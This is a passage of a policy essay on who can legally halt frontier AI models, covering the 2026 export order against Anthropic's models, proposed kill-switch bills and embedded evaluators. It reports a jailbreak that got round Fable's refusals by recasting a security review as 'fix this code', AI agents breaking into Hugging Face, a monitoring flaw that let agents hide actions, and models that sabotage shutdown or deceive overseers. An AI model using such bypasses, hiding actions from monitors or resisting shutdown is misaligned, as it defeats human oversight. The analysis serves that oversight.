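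Fines of that size would hardly trouble a large company, but China can also cut a service off from its users. App stores must refuse or remove an offending human-like app. The state internet regulator can ask other bodies to take technical measures against generative AI services based abroad, which presumably means blocking them. Both measures leave the model running, however, and its developer can still use it.

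### American laws that require reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to an office within its Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

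Neither law lets the recipient halt the model. An emergency official who learns that a model has been evading its monitors can call the developer, but cannot use either law to order a shutdown. The only binding American requirement in Perez's survey to stop using a system is in California's AI Transparency Act, and it concerns labelling. A provider that learns a licensee has removed a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, but other users can continue.

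At the federal level, President Trump's Executive Order 14,409 of 2 June 2026 told officials to design a voluntary scheme with developers, who could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models, nor does it name anyone who can halt a release. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to halt two models.

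### The takedown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) to block dangerous uses, particularly in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned Fable release, and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

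On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on how its own researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that night or the next morning. One official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic left both models up, although an Anthropic source said officials had called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and given the company 90 minutes to take them down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

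At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model or let any "foreign person" use it, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

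Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, whose connections look much like those of Americans. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a way of checking nationality.

Lutnick seems to have expected this. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that evening that the order meant the model could not stay available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied. If the report is right, he used an export power to stop Americans from using an American model in the United States.

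### Was the bypass dangerous?

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers behind the Amazon report had prompted Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the researchers had used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Fable refused to review this code for security issues, but agreed when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the fixes, partly by hand, into scripts for testing the repairs.

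A bypass that yields nothing dangerous can still reveal a weakness, because a safeguard that fails on a harmless task might also fail on a harmful one. Officials had to decide before anyone could be sure. thezvi proposes a test using real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. The test is whether someone using the bypass can exploit that flaw with Fable. A positive result would have been a much stronger reason to act than the Amazon report. The government published no technical findings, so most of what the public knows about the bypass comes from Anthropic and an expert it chose.

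The administration also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials claimed that the company had failed to "honor" the recent executive order. This complaint is weak because the executive order's testing scheme was voluntary and did not yet exist.

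### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the department has done this fairly regularly for semiconductors and chip-making equipment going to China. A chip physically leaves the country, but when someone abroad sends Fable a question and receives an answer, the weights stay on the server.

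According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department lacked it.

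The government could reply that a rival might question a model enough to train a copy on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because export rules let companies give compiled software to foreigners in the United States even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code. The essay also notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, to impose a ban on foreigners of every nationality.

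Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a court to stop. Anthropic negotiated rather than suing. thezvi thought Anthropic might well win in court, but that suing could end any chance of a settlement and look like a declaration of war on the White House.

The decision also went through little process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a fair and transparent statutory process based on technical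 facts. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company has since circulated a draft bill that would leave the decision to a federal judge.

### How the models came back

Lutnick's letter included instructions for applying for a licence, but no security standard for the models to meet. Anthropic's technical staff met officials on 15 June to find out what would satisfy them. In the meantime, organizations that had been using Mythos to repair software had to stop. The administration also refused the British prime minister's request to exempt British nationals and companies, according to reports quoted by thezvi. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, so the ban threatened to shut out one of the bodies best placed to judge whether the model was safe.

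On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say he had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could use it too. So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because the government knew who would use it. Fable, the public version, remained unavailable.

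Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Lutnick formally withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore more partners' access to Mythos.

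Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government research. The company presents these as its own commitments, and some extend work it was already doing, but a developer with its two best models offline has a strong incentive to offer concessions. A halt without a clear restart condition can give the overseer influence over much more than the fault that prompted it.

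### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed a release in the same month without being ordered to. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

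On 26 June OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that the company planned to start with 20 partners and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration then lifted the restrictions, and OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

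OpenAI complied reluctantly, writing that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", according to the University of Georgia page *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024, so OpenAI would not have faced a fine or prosecution for breaking them.

OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that voluntary requests work on their own. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had left its models up after an informal demand and promptly received a binding order. One person familiar with that order had told Axios that it created "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by agreeing, since it delayed a broad launch by about two weeks and did not have to withdraw a product from existing customers.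 It said the limited preview was the best route to a wider release.

### Would an export order stop a training run?

The Commerce Department had no access to Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of the department's letter. It objected to the order but never refused to obey it. Anthropic had not acted on the telephone call earlier that day, which suggests that it complied because of the threat of prosecution. But the company was also unusually easy to halt because it had kept the weights private, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had customers who would have noticed at once if it had disobeyed.

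The letter covered two finished models and the people who could receive or use them. If American engineers train a new model on American servers and keep it there, they export nothing. A similar order could disrupt training by barring foreign engineers from the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that direct access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. But the American staff could still supervise a training run already under way.

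The Defense Production Act might offer a more direct route. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an older legal memorandum, suggests that the government could in theory use the Act to require unlicensed companies to prioritise other work over developing dangerous models. Such an aggressive use is unlikely, according to the memorandum, and the Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

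Export law is also of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, because the rules generally exempt software that is freely available to the public.

If Anthropic had refused in June, the department would have needed someone else to shut the models down. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable through their cloud services, but Lutnick addressed his letter only to Anthropic. None of the laws in force that Perez surveyed provides for halting a model at the servers, the processors or the power supply.

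## Who could order a halt under the bills and plans now proposed?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two models offline by interpreting an export rule broadly, but it had no obvious power to stop a training run. Members of Congress, California officials, an advocacy group and Anthropic have since proposed an explicit power to halt frontier models. None of these proposals had become law by mid-November 2026.

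### Where the proposals stand

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give that power to the secretary of homeland security. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give it to the commerce secretary. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

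In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating an AI safety bill with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold (Newsquawk, 2026). President Trump has suggested that he would not sign such a bill because he thinks existing powers are adequate.

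Anthropic has its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, which Politico revealed on 16 October. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts dated 5 November, calls it an early, private draft. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a framework for a federal law.

California's plan is *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated 16 November that Governor Gavin Newsom released two days later. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch, but he ordered the report after this summer's hacking incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The report's recommendations are not binding until the state legislature acts on them, and legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December.

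| Proposal | Who orders the halt | Trigger | Training and internal use | Court before or after | Penalty | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | Internal use, probably; training not named | After | Up to $20 million a day | No end date or restart condition |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Both | After, and normally only once the order is final | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Lapses after 45 days, or 90 if final (renewable); sooner if the risk ends |
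| AEGIS draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | The same figures, from three causes | Internal use; training unclear | Before | Contempt of court | When the court lifts it |
| Senate draft | Undecided | Undecided | Reports mention only releases | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| ARI framework | Senior federal officials named in the law | Present or imminent severe harm | Both | After, at the government's request | No figure | Lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
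| California report | State officials | Imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of losing control | Halts "a model"; neither named | After | No figure | Officials lift it once the danger passes |

### Which activities could an order stop?

The Kill Switch Act covers a company if it sells access to a model that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and if it earned at least $500 million from that model in the previous year. The bill doesn't cover a developer that doesn't sell access to its models, however capable they are. But once a company qualifies through its commercial models, the secretary could probably also order it to stop running an unreleased one, because the bill defines a covered model only by the cost of its computing. The bill's list of actions the secretary may order includes stopping the model from answering requests, cutting off users and shutting it down,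 but not stopping training.

The FRONTIER Act expressly allows the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use". An order can cover part of an activity, such as use by certain people or for certain purposes. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any modified version of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs.

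The bill's definitions may not cover a training run in progress. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that someone makes available or uses in commerce. A developer on day 40 of a 90-day run could argue that its unfinished model meets neither test. A court might well reject the argument, because orders against "development" would otherwise achieve little. ARI avoids the problem by including any model "undergoing training intended to use" that much computing.

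The FRONTIER Act might not cover a federal project at all. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so the commerce secretary would have little basis for halting a lawful government training run.

The bill also applies nullity to the government. It makes the secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other attempt to do so is unenforceable, and the developer can sue. This is a sensible use of nullity, but it applies only if the official relies on that ground. A commerce secretary who wanted to repeat the June order could avoid the restriction by saying that the aim was to keep technology from a foreign army.

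Anthropic's draft would also bar other federal bodies from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report. But Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. His statement appears in thezvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If Cimino is right, Commerce could avoid the judge, the draft's main safeguard against abuse, by sending another letter like Lutnick's.

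Cimino presented the power over internal use as a response to this summer's incidents, and thezvi, who disliked most of the draft, called it a big improvement. Press accounts of the draft mention "development" only in the ban on other agencies, so it is unclear whether the judge could stop a training run. Reports on the Senate talks describe a power to block releases, which would not cover training or internal use.

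California's proposed emergency shutdown power might survive the FRONTIER Act. The bill would override state laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, submit to outside audits or report incidents, but it doesn't list emergency shutdowns among the subjects it covers. California could still lose the audits and reports it would use to decide when to halt a model.

### An evaluator's finding on a Monday

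Suppose a large developer sells several models and uses a new one only in-house. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an outside evaluator concludes that the new model could at any moment launch a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the developer wants to keep using the model.

Under ARI's framework, a senior official could order a binding halt that morning, effective at once, after a report from an examiner. Examiners, who at first would all work for the government, must immediately report an imminent risk that neither the federal standards nor the developer's own safety plan addresses. The order would lapse on Thursday morning unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would continue while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period, whose length ARI does not specify. If the safety plan did address the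 risk, it would already have to say when the developer must stop.

California could also act on Monday if its legislature adopted the report. Officials would need compelling evidence and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain its system. On that reading, officials would first have to ask the developer to contain it, which might take an hour, or days if the developer proposed half-measures.

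The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations, which are private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. If an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk on a Monday morning, it would have to tell the commerce secretary as soon as practicable, and by Thursday morning at the latest. The secretary could issue a provisional order the day the report arrived, before completing a formal finding. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to wait. If the secretary acted immediately, a halt could be ordered on Monday, or on Thursday if the evaluator used all its time. The bill sets no deadline for the secretary, who may decide to do nothing.

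A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. If both used all their time, the secretary would have only five days to issue a final order before the halt lapsed, and could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. Until there is a final order, a court may review the halt only if the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. For the training run in the earlier example, 45 idle days would cost $90 million in rent before a judge looked at the evidence. ARI's 72-hour limit seems much better on this point because it lets the government act just as quickly but makes it justify the halt within days.

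The FRONTIER Act handles restarts better. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. If the developer meets those conditions, the secretary must rescind the order. The secretary has 14 days to answer a request to rescind it. In June, Anthropic had no such conditions or deadline to rely on and had to send staff to ask officials what they wanted.

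Under Anthropic's draft, nothing would bind the developer until a judge signed an order, so it could lawfully go on using the model in the meantime. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report after completing its assessment, so if Monday's finding came halfway through, that period would not have begun. Commerce would then have to prepare its case and file it with the federal district court in Washington. A judge could conceivably sign the order that Monday if everyone rushed, but Friday or the following week seems more likely.

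Cimino compared this arrangement to the handling of urgent workplace and chemical hazards, where officials ask a court to intervene. Workplace inspectors do have to ask a court, but mine inspectors can act without one. thezvi argues that the workplace comparison fails because AI accidents may be irreversible, and that the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. I'm inclined to agree when the danger is expected within hours, provided the argument afterwards is quick, but there is time to ask a judge about a risk expected in a month.

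A halt under the Senate draft cannot be dated in the same way. Reuters reported that negotiators were considering a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release, and that companies could challenge the decision there (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). If the power covers only releases, there would never be a binding halt in the Monday case.

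The Kill Switch Act would not allow a halt order before an incident, because the secretary must determine that one "has occurred". If a model hid one of its actions from the developer's monitoring during ordinary work, the secretary could order a halt without waiting for a court. But the developer would have 15 days to report the incident, so the secretary might not learn of it until then. Hiding an action during a test would not count as an incident.

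The bill makes an exception for testing. Anadolu Agency notes that the Hugging Face attack, which the bill's sponsors cited, began in an evaluation and so might not have triggered the bill. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's systems are no longer in one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. An overseer trying to stop a similar attack could spend the first hours arguing about whether the test was over.

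### Would the evaluator make the finding?

The Monday case assumes that the evaluator is willing to report a client. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. An evaluator could still fear losing next year's contract. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported.

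The FRONTIER Act gives evaluators a reason to report problems. An evaluator can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. But the bill also shields evaluators from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes another reason to be careful. California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies. This would probably make evaluators more independent than a rule about payment would, because a developer could not choose a lenient evaluator.

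The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary act without an evaluator's report. But officials would seldom know much about a model that its developer used only in-house.

### Can a developer afford the fines?

Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, or about $129 million a day. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, about 15.5 per cent of that daily revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's maximum is $10 million a day, just under 8 per cent. Either fine might look like a tolerable business expense if obeying meant losing all the company's sales.

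A halt on one model wouldn't usually do that, since customers can often move to an older model. Suppose the halted model brings in 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, about $52 million a day, and half of those customers switch to another Anthropic model. The company would then lose about $26 million a day in sales by obeying, less whatever it saves by not running the halted model. A $20 million fine that was sure to be imposed would come close to outweighing the gain from defiance, but one with a 50 per cent chance of being imposed would not.

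Today's sales don't measure what a developer would lose by halting a training run or a model in internal use. In the earlier example, stopping the run cost the developer $2 million a day in rent. By the same formula, *p* × *f* > *c*, a $20 million fine would deter a developer that saw more than a 10 per cent chance of paying it. With a $10 million fine, that chance would have to be more than 20 per cent. This calculation omits the value of finishing before a competitor, which could be much larger than the rent.

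A flat fine is also a heavier burden on smaller companies. A developer that only just meets the Kill Switch Act's revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum daily fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act rises with turnover. At 3 per cent, it would be $1.41 billion for a company with annual turnover of $47 billion, which is equal to about 70 days of maximum fines under the Kill Switch Act.

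The penalties in both bills are maximums. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to be heard before fining it, and must consider whether it acted in good faith. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the developer corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A developer that defied an order for 30 days would risk a fine of up to $600 million, but might owe nothing if it could convince the secretary that a faulty shutdown system caused the violation.

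Measuring penalties against revenue also leaves out the sanctions that companies' managers may fear most. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to break it, faces up to 10 years in prison. The act also binds outsiders who know of the order and join in the forbidden activity. The attorney general can ask a court to enforce the order, and the court must do so if it finds an actual or imminent breach. The Kill Switch Act has no prison term, but it lets the secretary refer a case to the attorney general, who can also go to court. A company that defied a court order would risk being held in contempt.

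Anthropic's quick compliance in June suggests that such threats matter more than the arithmetic. A state-funded developer, or a private one that expected its model to give it a decisive lead, might care much less about them.

### Are 50 casualties and $1 billion too much to require?

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government must show a risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In Anthropic's draft, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list is longer, and includes chemical and nuclear weapons and a model that commits extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

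Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model likely to kill only a few people, and that the draft leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. thezvi makes a similar complaint about reporting duties, arguing that any reasonable person would want a company to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which fell far below either figure.

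Cimino replied that the figures came directly from existing California law and would leave companies' legal liability and the government's other tools intact, though he said it was probably time to reconsider them. California did adopt the figures first, in SB 53, but CalMatters describes that law as a compromise after the 2024 veto, requiring transparency instead of regulatory control. Their use in SB 53 is therefore not enough to justify them in a halt power, where a high threshold means that nobody can order the developer to stop, not just that some dangers go unreported.

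One defence of a high threshold is that a power to shut down a major company's product is easy to abuse, so the law should reserve it for disasters. Cimino made the same argument for requiring a judge. Ordinary software failures can cost businesses $100 million without anyone thinking the government should be able to switch off the supplier. Regulators can deal with fraud through consumer law, and victims can sue. Obernolte said that his bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Capitol Releases, and a high threshold fits that aim.

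Neither text requires the damage to have happened already, although critics sometimes treat the figures as a count of past victims. Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the FRONTIER Act requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk that is present or impending, so an official could cite a small break-in as evidence that a much larger one was close. The Hugging Face attack might have justified an order on that basis if experts had concluded that the same agents could soon reach a bank or a power grid.

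The figures still produce some odd results. A model certain to help someone kill 40 people falls below the threshold, while one with a 5 per cent chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths may exceed it, even though the average tolls are similar, at 40 and 50. Evaluators can rarely estimate a model's possible victims precisely enough to tell 40 from 60, so a developer could contest the estimate even when everyone agreed that the model was dangerous.

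The same 50 casualties are harder to establish under Anthropic's draft than under the FRONTIER Act, because Commerce must persuade a judge before a halt takes effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court reviewing a final order asks only whether the commerce secretary acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, so a reasonable estimate could stand even if it might be wrong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

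The Kill Switch Act requires much less harm. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage is enough if the developer or operator did not intend the conduct that caused it. No harm is required if the model sabotages a shutdown, hides something from its monitors or pursues a goal nobody intended. Read literally, this could cover an agent that deletes a customer's files in pursuit of such a goal, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate. Sabotage, concealment and unintended goals are useful warning signs, and an overseer would want to act on them before anyone died. The bill would be stronger if it also let the secretary act on good evidence that such an incident was about to happen.

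California's recommendation combines the two approaches. Officials could act before an imminent catastrophe, or on a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, without having to estimate the number of victims. ARI's "severe harm" has no numerical threshold either. Looser wording gives the overseer more room to stop a danger that legislators did not foresee, but it also makes it easier for a hostile official to justify a halt with an invented danger. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a low threshold for a halt of a few days and a higher one for extending it. None of the proposals does quite this, though the FRONTIER Act requires less evidence at the provisional stage.

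Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, opposes the Kill Switch Act. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use it immediately against a cyber intrusion, and more likely to misuse it. He also thinks that companies would do only what the law required instead of competing on safety, and that American developers would fall behind foreign ones the law didn't cover. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, disagrees about competition, saying in a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers able to shut down their agents would ship faster and win customers.

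Thierer's doubt about speed is reasonable for an attack that lasts minutes, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Anthropic took less than five hours to comply in June. An order could have shortened the Hugging Face attack if someone had known about it. But OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

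## Can a contract or a company charter give an outsider the power to halt?

An evaluator working inside OpenAI in July might have traced the attack on Hugging Face to the company's agents before the 20th. A developer can give outside evaluators this access by contract, without waiting for Congress. It can also use its charter to give a safety committee the power to halt. But the developer can often take back the access or power it grants, so each arrangement should be judged by what happens after the developer refuses to stop.

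### Evaluators with desks but no veto

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down. As a first step, he wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows the training and safety practices it claims to, and would report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "we will do the same", quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

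Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors, however, are backed by an authority that can give orders, even if it hesitates to, as FINMA did over Credit Suisse. Amodei did not propose such backing for his evaluators. According to The Decoder, though, he had called in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk.

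The first team of evaluators, from the nonprofit METR, started in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic fears the design could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share it when the stakes are high enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

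Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can redact passages that fall into narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can object publicly to the redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. If SecureBio thought a model could help someone make a pathogen and Anthropic disagreed, the company could stop it from publishing that view.

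OpenAI had run a smaller pilot before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who was escorted on site. They found several flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut from it. When METR's team moved into Anthropic in October, OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude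 de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

### When the evaluator disagrees

METR and Anthropic disagreed in public within weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and said Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

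Her view drew on a second report published the same day, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that the company would release its own analysis. He also said the review had begun well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

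An embedded evaluator that was refused would have much the same remedy. It could say publicly that it disagreed with the company and roughly why, and the company would then respond. This would help somewhat if the developer were preparing to sell shares, because investors would notice a serious warning. But METR could not make Anthropic slow down or treat the threshold as crossed.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses these ties, which Gyges says might disqualify an accountant from doing an audit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives some support to the point about staff numbers, reporting that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having money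 to pay them.

SE Gyges' most important objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. On this view, the access that Nolan (2026) described as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* lasts only as long as Anthropic wants. The objection seems too strong for an evaluator whose job is to inform the public, because METR did publish findings that Anthropic might have preferred to present differently. It is much more convincing about the power to halt. Revoking METR's access over an awkward report would look bad and gain Anthropic little, but revoking it to save a valuable training run might well be worth the embarrassment.

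### From evaluator to supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator becomes a supervisor only with independent pay, a way to escalate concerns, and the authority to stop something. METR partly meets the first condition. According to Tom's Hardware, it takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies. Anthropic also uses Accenture as an evaluator, but the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, so an Accenture team that raised the alarm would put a large business relationship at risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no developer could stop paying an evaluator it disliked.

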